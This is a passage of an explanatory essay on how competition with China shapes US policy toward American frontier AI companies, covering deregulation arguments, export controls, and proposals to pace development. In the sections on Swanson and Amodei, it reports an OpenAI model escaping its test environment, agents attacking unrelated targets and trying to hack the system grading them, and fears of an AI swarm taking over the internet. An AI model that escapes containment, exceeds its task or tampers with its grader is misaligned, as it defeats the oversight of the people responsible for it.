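# How foreign AI competition shapes government policy toward domestic AI companies

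## The companies, the rivals and the powers governments hold over them

A handful of companies train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Their governments have to decide how far to restrain these frontier AI companies, through duties and limits on how they develop, release or sell their products, and how far to support them, with contracts, permits, energy, subsidies or relief from rules. In the United States, politicians of both parties cite China when debating that decision. The most familiar argument, the competition argument, is that if Washington restrains American companies, Chinese ones will catch up or overtake them. But people also cite the same rivalry to argue for tighter limits on chip sales, slower development or a bigger role for the state.

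### The companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, is the best known of the American companies. Its main rivals at home are Anthropic (the Claude models), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Meta, the owner of Facebook, also competes with them. Its Llama models were for a time the standard choice among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Nvidia matters here mostly as a supplier. It designs the leading chips for compute, the computing power used to train and run models.

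Chinese contenders include DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Hangzhou hedge fund; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, with its Qwen models; Moonshot AI in Beijing, with Kimi; Z.ai, also called Zhipu, with GLM; and the Shanghai companies MiniMax and StepFun. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse all six of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said distillation was a common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

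American companies spend far more on AI than their Chinese rivals. Chan (2026) compared the sums for a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four biggest American cloud and internet groups planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chinese startups are much smaller than Alibaba. Fortune (2026) reported that MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and an adjusted loss of $250 million. Chan judged in April that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by "several months or more".

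The Chinese companies compete on price and openness. Almost all of them give their models away under permissive licences, and they charge little to run them. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable model in July 2026, $15 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and about $0.87 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one week that month, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American firms used through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. OpenRouter mainly serves developers who shop around, so the share across the whole economy is probably lower.

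Chinese AI companies compete with American ones, but they now also supply American businesses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American phone networks. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

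### Why governments care which country leads

The military reason is that armed forces expect AI to improve both attack and defence. The gain is already concrete in computer security, where the House Homeland Security Committee cited an American developer's finding that a freely downloadable Z.ai model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. On the economic side, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told senators as early as 2016 that having the world's most powerful economy will eventually require having the most AI-driven one (*Statement of Greg Brockman*). On standards, former American ambassador Stephan Lang argued in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* that countries which adopt American models and hardware may also adopt American values, whereas China treats networks as a means of controlling speech.

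All of this assumes that we can tell who is leading. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are running "several different AI races" and giving more weight to cheap, efficient models, wide adoption, and robots and factories than to reaching human-level general intelligence first. A country could have the most capable model but trail in the number of businesses that use its technology, and a policy that helps with one may not help with the other.

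### Two separate questions

One question is whether foreign competition gives a government reason to restrain its AI companies or to support them. Members of Congress agree that competition with China matters but disagree about which policies it justifies. Roll Call reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has cited Chinese competition in arguing for faster permits. The Trump administration cites it in arguing for less regulation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the same competition in demanding a limit on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which would restrain Nvidia. President Trump also made the competition argument in May 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on frontier models because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reported.

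The other question is how rivalry affects a government's leverage, meaning its ability to get a company to do what it would not otherwise do. Rivalry might weaken that leverage, because a company can answer almost any demand by arguing that complying would help China, and officials who believe this will hesitate to punish a national champion. Rivalry might also strengthen it, because a government that treats AI as a matter of national security can use powers it would never use on an ordinary software firm, and the companies come to need its energy permits, contracts and protection from foreign copying.

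The policy an official favours can differ from what the government has the power to do. An official may conclude that competition with China calls for restraint, then find that the companies can ignore a request for it. Another may favour supporting the companies, which gives the government leverage because it can later withhold that support.

### What a government can use

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the narrative of an AI race is "used to unlock" other policies, including preemption of state laws, faster construction, government purchasing and export controls. He said each should be judged on its own merits. Governments also have policy tools beyond these.

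| Instrument | How it works |
|---|---|
| Safety law | A legislature sets duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, and a regulator or court penalises companies that fail to meet them. |
| Pre-release testing | Officials examine a model for dangerous abilities before its general release. Companies may volunteer for this, or the law may require it. |
| Preemption | Federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies then face one national rule, or no rule if Congress puts nothing in place of the state laws. |
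| Export controls | The government forbids or licenses sales of goods or technology abroad, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. |
| Procurement | Agencies choose whose models to buy and on what terms. A supply-chain risk designation goes further and bars a supplier from defence work; Washington previously used it against foreign companies. |
| Defense Production Act | This 1950 law lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs, for instance by filling government orders ahead of other customers. |
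| Antitrust law | Enforcers can block mergers or sue a dominant company. The same law limits agreements between competitors, which may include an agreement to slow down together. |
| Subsidies | Grants, tax credits, cheap loans or free compute lower a company's costs, often with conditions attached. |
| Permits | Agencies decide how quickly companies can build data centres and the power supply for them. |
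| Equity stakes | The government becomes a shareholder, with a claim on profits and sometimes a vote. Washington took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. |

Few of these powers only restrain companies or only support them. Permitting can help or hurt a company, depending on how quickly permits are granted. An export control aimed at China reduces Nvidia's sales but may protect OpenAI from a better-equipped competitor. Governments can also restrict the models themselves. In June 2026, American officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's two strongest models. According to Gordon, Z.ai announced its GLM-5.2 model within days, with a message that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

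China uses more of the policy tools that support AI companies, and uses them more openly. The House Homeland Security Committee found that China's leading developers run heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help to cover.

In the United States, developers choose whether to let the federal government test their new models. The order that Trump eventually signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order calls this framework voluntary, and a separate clause says that this part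 of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

At the end of September, the heads of the main American AI companies came to the White House, and six firms signed another voluntary accord, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

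Congress has moved more slowly. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late September, Congress looked unable to pass a major AI law before the November elections. Officials who want more from a company than it will volunteer therefore have to use older powers over trade, defence and purchasing, which Congress mostly wrote with other industries in mind.

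### How the argument grew in Washington

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, warned about foreign competition in AI before most of today's AI companies were prominent. On 30 November 2016, he chaired the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. In remarks his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, he said the United States was the leader, "but that could soon change", and that ceding the lead to China, Russia or others could have implications for national security. His evidence about China was thin, consisting of a newspaper's remark on the mood of the Chinese internet industry.

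Brockman, speaking for OpenAI, then a non-profit, told the senators that America had "a lead, but hardly a monopoly", and noted that Chinese teams had just won the top categories of an image-recognition contest. He wanted more public money for basic research, more trained researchers, public contests to measure progress, and early coordination between companies and government on safety. He also attributed America's position to the practice of publishing everything, which the leading American companies have since largely dropped and Chinese ones have taken up. At that stage, competition with China was an argument for spending and openness, and hardly one for relief from regulation, because there was little regulation.

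The rivalry first led to binding rules in the chip trade. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023. These rules targeted China by limiting what American companies could sell there. According to figures Chan gave, Nvidia held 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

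On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. The same day, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 performed close to the level of the best American systems and apparently cost very little. A week later Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% in a day, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. Meyer (2025) reported that Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, just days after he announced a privately funded $500 billion push to build AI infrastructure.

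Before R1, the claim that China might catch up had rested largely on plans and trends. R1 sharpened the debate by providing an actual example, but people drew different conclusions from it. Gordon took it to show that Chinese developers could keep innovating on second-tier hardware, which counts against the chip controls. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, suggested on the day of the crash that the danger to the controls might be smaller than many assumed. The training cost is also disputed. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory calls DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of data distilled from American models. A cheap, independent success would suggest that American restraint quickly gives ground to China, but if R1 relied heavily on American models, the remedy might be to protect those models, whatever rules their makers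 face at home.

At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, called talk of winning the AI race "commonplace" and worried that lawmakers kept repeating the line without strategies to match, Roll Call reported.

### Four positions

There are four competing views on how competition with China should affect US policy toward American AI companies. People who accept the competition argument hold that domestic rules would give China the lead, and that the US government should remove obstacles for American companies. Supporters of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development, would slow American companies while using export controls and action against distillation to slow Chinese ones. Advocates of stronger state direction believe national power depends on AI, so it is too important to leave to private companies.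 Critics of the race framing accept that the competition is real but reply that it is little help in deciding which domestic rules are good.

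## The case that domestic rules would hand the lead to China

People who make the competition argument rarely set it out step by step. It usually takes up a sentence or two of a speech, a post or an opening statement. Assembled from those, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Leading in AI matters greatly, because the leading country will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military power.
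2. The American lead over China is small, a matter of months.
3. Domestic rules slow American companies. They delay releases, take up money and staff, and put off founders and investors.
4. Chinese companies will not slow down in step, since American rules do not govern their work and their own government wants them to catch up.
5. Domestic rules would therefore forfeit the lead.

Officials have said the most about why leadership matters. In July 2025, presidential advisers including Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", wrote that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem would set the standards for everyone else and "reap broad economic and military benefits", as quoted in ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up*.

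The argument that domestic rules would hand the lead to China depends mostly on how much those rules slow American companies. Few of its opponents deny that AI matters or think a California statute would slow a laboratory in Beijing. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead. A rule that delays each new model by two weeks would reduce that lead to five and a half months. A rule that cuts the pace of American progress by a quarter would let China catch up in two years, if China kept up its own pace. If the cut were a twentieth, catching up would take ten years. The argument is therefore much stronger against some rules than others. Its more careful advocates direct it at requirements to get official approval before releasing a model and at separate sets of duties in each of the fifty states.

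### The argument in Washington in 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, four days before the DeepSeek stock market crash. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on AI in government, and the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

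In the order, Trump described Biden's policies as "barriers to American AI innovation", but he did not mention China or give an example of a model that those policies had delayed. So at this stage, the claim that rules slow companies was an assumption.

Vice President JD Vance made the case against regulation more specific on 11 February, at a summit of world leaders in Paris. His best-known line was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Spectator transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He said it exposed small firms to endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users as a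 result.

Compliance has a large fixed cost, which a company with thousands of staff can absorb and a company with ten cannot. This is a plausible way for rules to do damage, and other advocates also raise it. Vance also feared a less visible effect, that overregulation "deters innovators from taking the risks necessary", as quoted in VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*. He too did not name China, though TAG24's *JD Vance takes aim at European regulation and Beijing* interpreted his attack on "hostile foreign adversaries" who use AI to censor and surveil as aimed at China. The warning in Paris was that China would benefit if America followed Europe's example.

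Three months later, on 21 May 2025, Adam Thierer joined those two ideas in testimony to a House subcommittee. Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) argued that American developers risked "getting squeezed" between the "Brussels Effect" and the "Sacramento Effect". The first is the influence of strict European rules on what American companies do. The second, which he named after California's capital, is an excess of state and local mandates. He said that together they would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China.

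He argued partly from history. In the 1990s Congress left the internet largely free of special rules, and by 2022 the American digital economy had a gross output of over $4 trillion and provided 8.9 million jobs. Europe regulated more and, in his account, "decimated" its own technology sector. American legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months, and he asked the subcommittee to picture a founder in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. He proposed a moratorium on state AI rules, which he called a "learning period". He cited as precedents the 1998 law that stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 law that limited regulation of the young commercial spaceflight industry.

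The historical comparison supports Thierer's argument less than he wanted. Europe also had smaller capital markets and many national languages, and he did not try to separate their effects from those of regulation. The bill count covers proposals, and state legislatures pass only a small share of the bills introduced.

His better evidence came from Democrats. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had signed an AI law, then asked for a special session to repair it and for Congress to override it. Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". Complaints about the burden are hard to dismiss as industry talk when they come from the governors responsible for such laws. But the same cases show states correcting themselves, or trying to, without a federal moratorium.

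### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the AI plan that Trump had ordered. Its web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, says that for America to keep its leadership, its private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", and that neither Washington nor the states should "smother" such an important technology while it is young. The plan's requests to agencies followed from this position.

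| Agency | What the plan asks for |
|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and work with agencies to act on the answers. |
| Office of Management and Budget | Work with all agencies to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. |
| Agencies with discretionary money for AI | Consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, and limit the funds if those rules may make them less effective. |
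| Federal Communications Commission | Evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. |
| Federal Trade Commission | Have its Biden-era investigations reviewed, along with past orders and settlements, for anything that would "unduly burden AI innovation". |

The administration had thus concluded that red tape threatened American leadership before it asked the public which rules were to blame. The plan also has no test for "unnecessarily" or "unduly", though much depends on both words. In it, the administration promises not to interfere with states that pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but gives no example of one. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, an article for a privacy professionals' association, described the funding provision as another attempt to stop states from making their own AI rules.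 The R Street Institute, Thierer's institute, wanted more, and its *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* stressed that the administration would need Congress for a national framework. Votes and further orders on state law followed.

The claim that rules slow companies is better supported in the plan's chapter on infrastructure. The administration wrote that American energy capacity had barely grown since the 1970s while China had expanded its grid fast, and that environmental permitting made it almost impossible to build data centres and power plants quickly enough. It proposed to exempt more data-centre work from detailed environmental review, explore a single nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, and open federal land for construction. Permitting rules can cause measurable delays, but they are environmental rules that apply to anyone who builds on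 that scale. Evidence that they delay data centres is a poor guide to how much a duty to report safety incidents would burden AI companies.

Other chapters of America's AI Action Plan, the most prominent official statement of the competition argument, proposed restraints. The administration therefore did not believe that every rule would make America lose its lead. It wanted the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and it wanted new export controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the administration wanted this requirement enforced because it did not trust "voluntary attestation". The government would contract only with model developers whose systems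 it considered free of ideological bias.

America's AI Action Plan says that the bottleneck for AI is slow adoption, especially in large organisations such as hospitals. It attributes this partly to a complex regulatory landscape, but also to distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, some rules would speed up the adoption of AI in America, because cautious buyers are waiting for them.

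### What the companies asked for

The White House invited public comments while preparing the plan, and OpenAI submitted its own on 13 March 2025. It used the competition argument to support nearly every request. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's R1 showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal partnership in which companies would work with the government on testing and security in return for protection from state rules on frontier models. It counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year, and listed the resulting differences in regulation among China's advantages. It also asked the government to protect American developers' right to train on copyrighted works under fair use. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, it argued, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden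 administration's three-tier ranking of countries for chip exports, with China still shut out, but to move more countries into the top tier if they committed to "democratic AI". It also asked for help with energy and data centres, and for faster government purchasing of AI.

The copyright request deserves the most suspicion. Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission, and a ruling against the company could have cost it a great deal regardless of what happened in China. A Chinese developer that can train on everything does have an advantage over one that must license its material. But American companies have more money than their Chinese rivals to pay for licenses, and OpenAI did not show that paying for data would slow it down enough to matter. The finished plan contained no copyright measure.

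Other companies cited the same rivalry to argue for different policies. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models and wanted room to train on copyrighted material, but it complained that the Biden export rules disproportionately burdened American cloud providers, including itself. Meta asked for protection of fair use too, and presented open-weight models, its speciality at the time, as the way to beat China. Anthropic instead asked for tighter chip controls, including on the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and urged the government to build up its ability to test models for national security risks. All four companies agreed that China was the rival, and each asked for policies that suited its business or its existing views.

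Businesses further from frontier AI development cared more about construction and customers. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects friendly reactions to the plan. In it, the chip designer Arm welcomed faster building of data centres and the promotion of American exports. Aaron Levie of the software company Box praised a mission to win the race "by removing roadblocks or aiding adoption". The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, mentioned permits, workforce training and "clear frameworks". Such frameworks are still rules, and large companies often prefer a single national set of rules to none.

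### Sacks and the short lead

David Sacks has made the most influential version of the argument in 2026. Sacks, a venture capitalist, left his post as White House AI czar in March, but he chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and still speaks for the administration's approach. On 8 June he warned that America leads by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Estimates of the lead vary widely. A short lead strengthens his case, because a delay that would hardly matter to a country five years ahead could be decisive for one that is half a year ahead.

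In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Sacks told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he said the companies were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it built. He also told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, praised his reply as proof that the companies needed no permission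 from Washington.

This fits badly with the warning about the lead. If a delay of some months would hand the race to China, it would do so whether a regulator imposed it or Anthropic and OpenAI chose it. Sacks could answer that when one company slows down alone, another American company takes its place and the country keeps its pace, whereas a binding rule or an agreement among all the leading companies would stop them all at once. That answer is consistent, but it also explains why the companies want coordination, since each expects to lose customers and staff to the others if it slows down alone.

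The remaining argument is about market power at home. Critics say that the largest AI companies want regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to suit themselves and keep newcomers out. An approval process would require test results, lawyers and time, which cost a small developer a far greater share of its budget than they cost OpenAI. The agency would also need technical advice, and the best-qualified advisers work for the leading companies, so a newcomer could have to wait for a licence under tests that its competitors helped to write.

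Sacks applied this argument on 30 November to legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that month. Axios reported that he called the plan "regulatory capture". He objected specifically to its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, a measure of the total computation used to train a model. That is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used for the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so the duties could fall on smaller developers and give richer ones an edge. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but Congress could answer it by raising the number, which would exempt the smaller developers and put the costs on the companies that Sacks accuses of seeking an advantage.

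### When the rival's model is a free download

Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped coding leaderboards within a day of its release in July 2026. Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race", pointing to American regulation. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected other explanations. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, questioned what American companies were getting for about $1 trillion of investment when China had spent so much less.

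Two weeks later the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a fuller case. Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, wrote that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best American models at lower cost, and that China was "no longer nine months behind". He warned that a "bureaucratic AI 'safety' mindset" could imperil much of the more than $6 trillion that American firms planned to invest in chips, power and buildings over five years. He cited a moratorium on data centres in New York and the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as examples of the danger.

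His best example is those restrictions, which officials placed on Anthropic's Fable model because they feared what it could do in a cyberattack. Swanson wrote that a month later, cheap Chinese models that anyone could download might nearly match those abilities. If so, the restriction lost an American company business and added at most a few weeks of safety. Strong open models can also help defenders. By his account, the software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to repel an attack by an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment. He concluded that robust competition is often the best regulation, and he suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect "one or two current leaders".

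This argument works well against limits on who may use a model. It is much weaker against duties to report accidents or protect a model's parameters from theft, because those duties can be useful whatever a Chinese company gives away. It also fits poorly with the older claim that rules will make America lose its lead. If Swanson is right, China closed most of the gap during eighteen months when the White House was removing federal rules. The June restrictions came only weeks before Kimi K3, too late to explain it. Kimi K3 is therefore not evidence that regulation caused the loss, though one can still argue that a country with no margin left cannot bear new burdens.

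### The laws companies already live under

American AI companies have always worked under legal restraints. People can sue them for negligence or defective products, and state attorneys general can pursue them for deceiving consumers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026, and American companies have since released their strongest models yet. Opponents of the claim that regulation would hand China the lead can fairly ask what damage these rules have done.

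Supporters of the position concede part of this. In his testimony, Thierer listed existing civil rights statutes, product recalls, product defect rules and common-law remedies to show that a moratorium on new AI rules would not leave consumers unprotected. Sacks trusts product liability to discipline the companies. But if those laws do restrain companies, then a country can restrain its AI companies and still lead the world, and the dispute is about which restraints do too much harm.

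Advocates have two good replies. The first is that liability lets a company release a product and pay later if it injures someone, while an approval regime delays every product, including the harmless ones, which matters in a race measured in months. This reply is weakest for the disasters that most worry supporters of AI safety laws, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The second is that the harm from regulation is hard to see. Nobody keeps a record of the company that Thierer's founder decided not to start, and SB 53 spares small developers most of its duties, so the success of Anthropic and OpenAI under it is little evidence of what a heavier law would do to others. That is true, but it leaves advocates with little direct evidence for their most important premise.

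Relying on liability also complicates the push for preemption, because product liability in the United States is mostly state law. American courts have also traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. The European Union, often cited as a cautionary example, has gone further. Constantin noted in September that from 9 December 2026 the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. Thierer would let states keep technology-neutral laws, provided they did not interfere with interstate commerce in AI. A broader federal override could block the lawsuits that Sacks offers as the alternative to regulation.

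## The case for slowing domestic companies while holding rivals back

Supporters of pacing accept much of the competition argument, but not its conclusion that the US government must leave American companies alone. The argument depends on the assumption that China's speed is fixed, so every month of American delay is a month lost. If the United States can slow China down too, it has time to make its own models safe.

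Suppose American AI companies are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If testing and safety research slow them by four months, they still lead by eight. If chip shortages also delay Chinese developers by four months over the same period, the lead returns to twelve. But if American companies were only three months ahead, the same four-month delay would put them behind unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Slowing American companies without falling behind therefore requires a large lead, a way to hold China back, or an agreement with Beijing.

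Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the position in a policy paper and three essays between May and November 2026. They asked more of American companies each time.

### Why a close race is dangerous

Amodei wrote an essay on export controls after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that the cost of AI had already been falling and that people who had not followed the field were therefore misreading a cheap Chinese model. If costs were falling for everyone, R1 was weak evidence that advanced chips no longer mattered.

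Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) explains why the size of America's lead matters for safety. It compares a future in which America is well ahead with one in which Chinese developers are level with American ones. In a close race, Anthropic wrote, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent safety measures, and governments might hesitate to pass safety policies "for fear of falling behind". Anthropic was in effect predicting that governments would accept the competition argument in a close enough race, and it wanted a big lead partly to prevent that.

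The paper put the American lead at several months or more and said that Washington might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It attributed the narrow gap to two workarounds. Chinese developers smuggle restricted chips or rent them in data centres abroad. American export law does not prevent the renting because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese developers also distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic asked the government to close both routes and to promote American AI overseas.

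It also argued that Chinese developers took fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. This is fair evidence that a Chinese lead would put models with weaker safeguards into circulation, but it does little to show that Beijing would refuse an agreement, since a government can order developers to add missing safeguards.

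Nothing in the paper's recommendations would have slowed an American company. They would all have fitted comfortably into Trump's AI Action Plan.

### From a bigger lead to binding rules

A month later, Amodei made the domestic half of the case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that transparency laws such as California's SB 53 had been the right approach while the risks were unclear. He thought that period had ended with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

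Under Amodei's proposal, any model above a compute threshold would have to pass tests by a qualified third party. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four areas and protect it from political favouritism.

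Amodei acknowledged that such rules can go wrong. He had learned from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy that when a company sets its requirements in advance, the least useful ones may take up 95% of its effort while serious risks go unlisted. He added that legislation is much harder to change than a voluntary policy. Thierer and Sacks could quote that passage with approval, but Amodei argued that regulators could now target dangers they had seen.

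On China, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other and share the economic benefits. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. The coalition would admit less democratic countries as they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. The plan depends on exclusion hurting China enough to make joining attractive, or at least enough to contain it. China has its own chip industry and gives its models away, so it may prefer to build a rival group.

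### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories included leading figures from all the major developers, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

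IFP, a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories to the employees' letter and finds three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that governments should therefore build the option of pacing development. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow development together if necessary, rather than to slow it right away. Governments cannot do this today because neither the United States nor China could check what the other was doing. The letter therefore included China from the start, while Amodei's June essay had excluded China until the country changed.

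### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By his account, a swarm of agents broke into targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

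He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so extra time would be useful. He wanted pacing to give companies time to make models safe and outsiders time to confirm it. His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order.

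Each frontier company would give **embedded evaluators** from outside organizations, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other companies. It requires almost no cooperation from China, because the company can keep developing its models while the evaluators work. The main risk is that more people would have access to secrets that Chinese developers want.

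**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is the obvious obstacle. Chinese companies would be outside the agreement and could continue at full speed, so this step is safe only while democracies are far enough ahead to slow down and can protect their lead. Amodei therefore also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ..." and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

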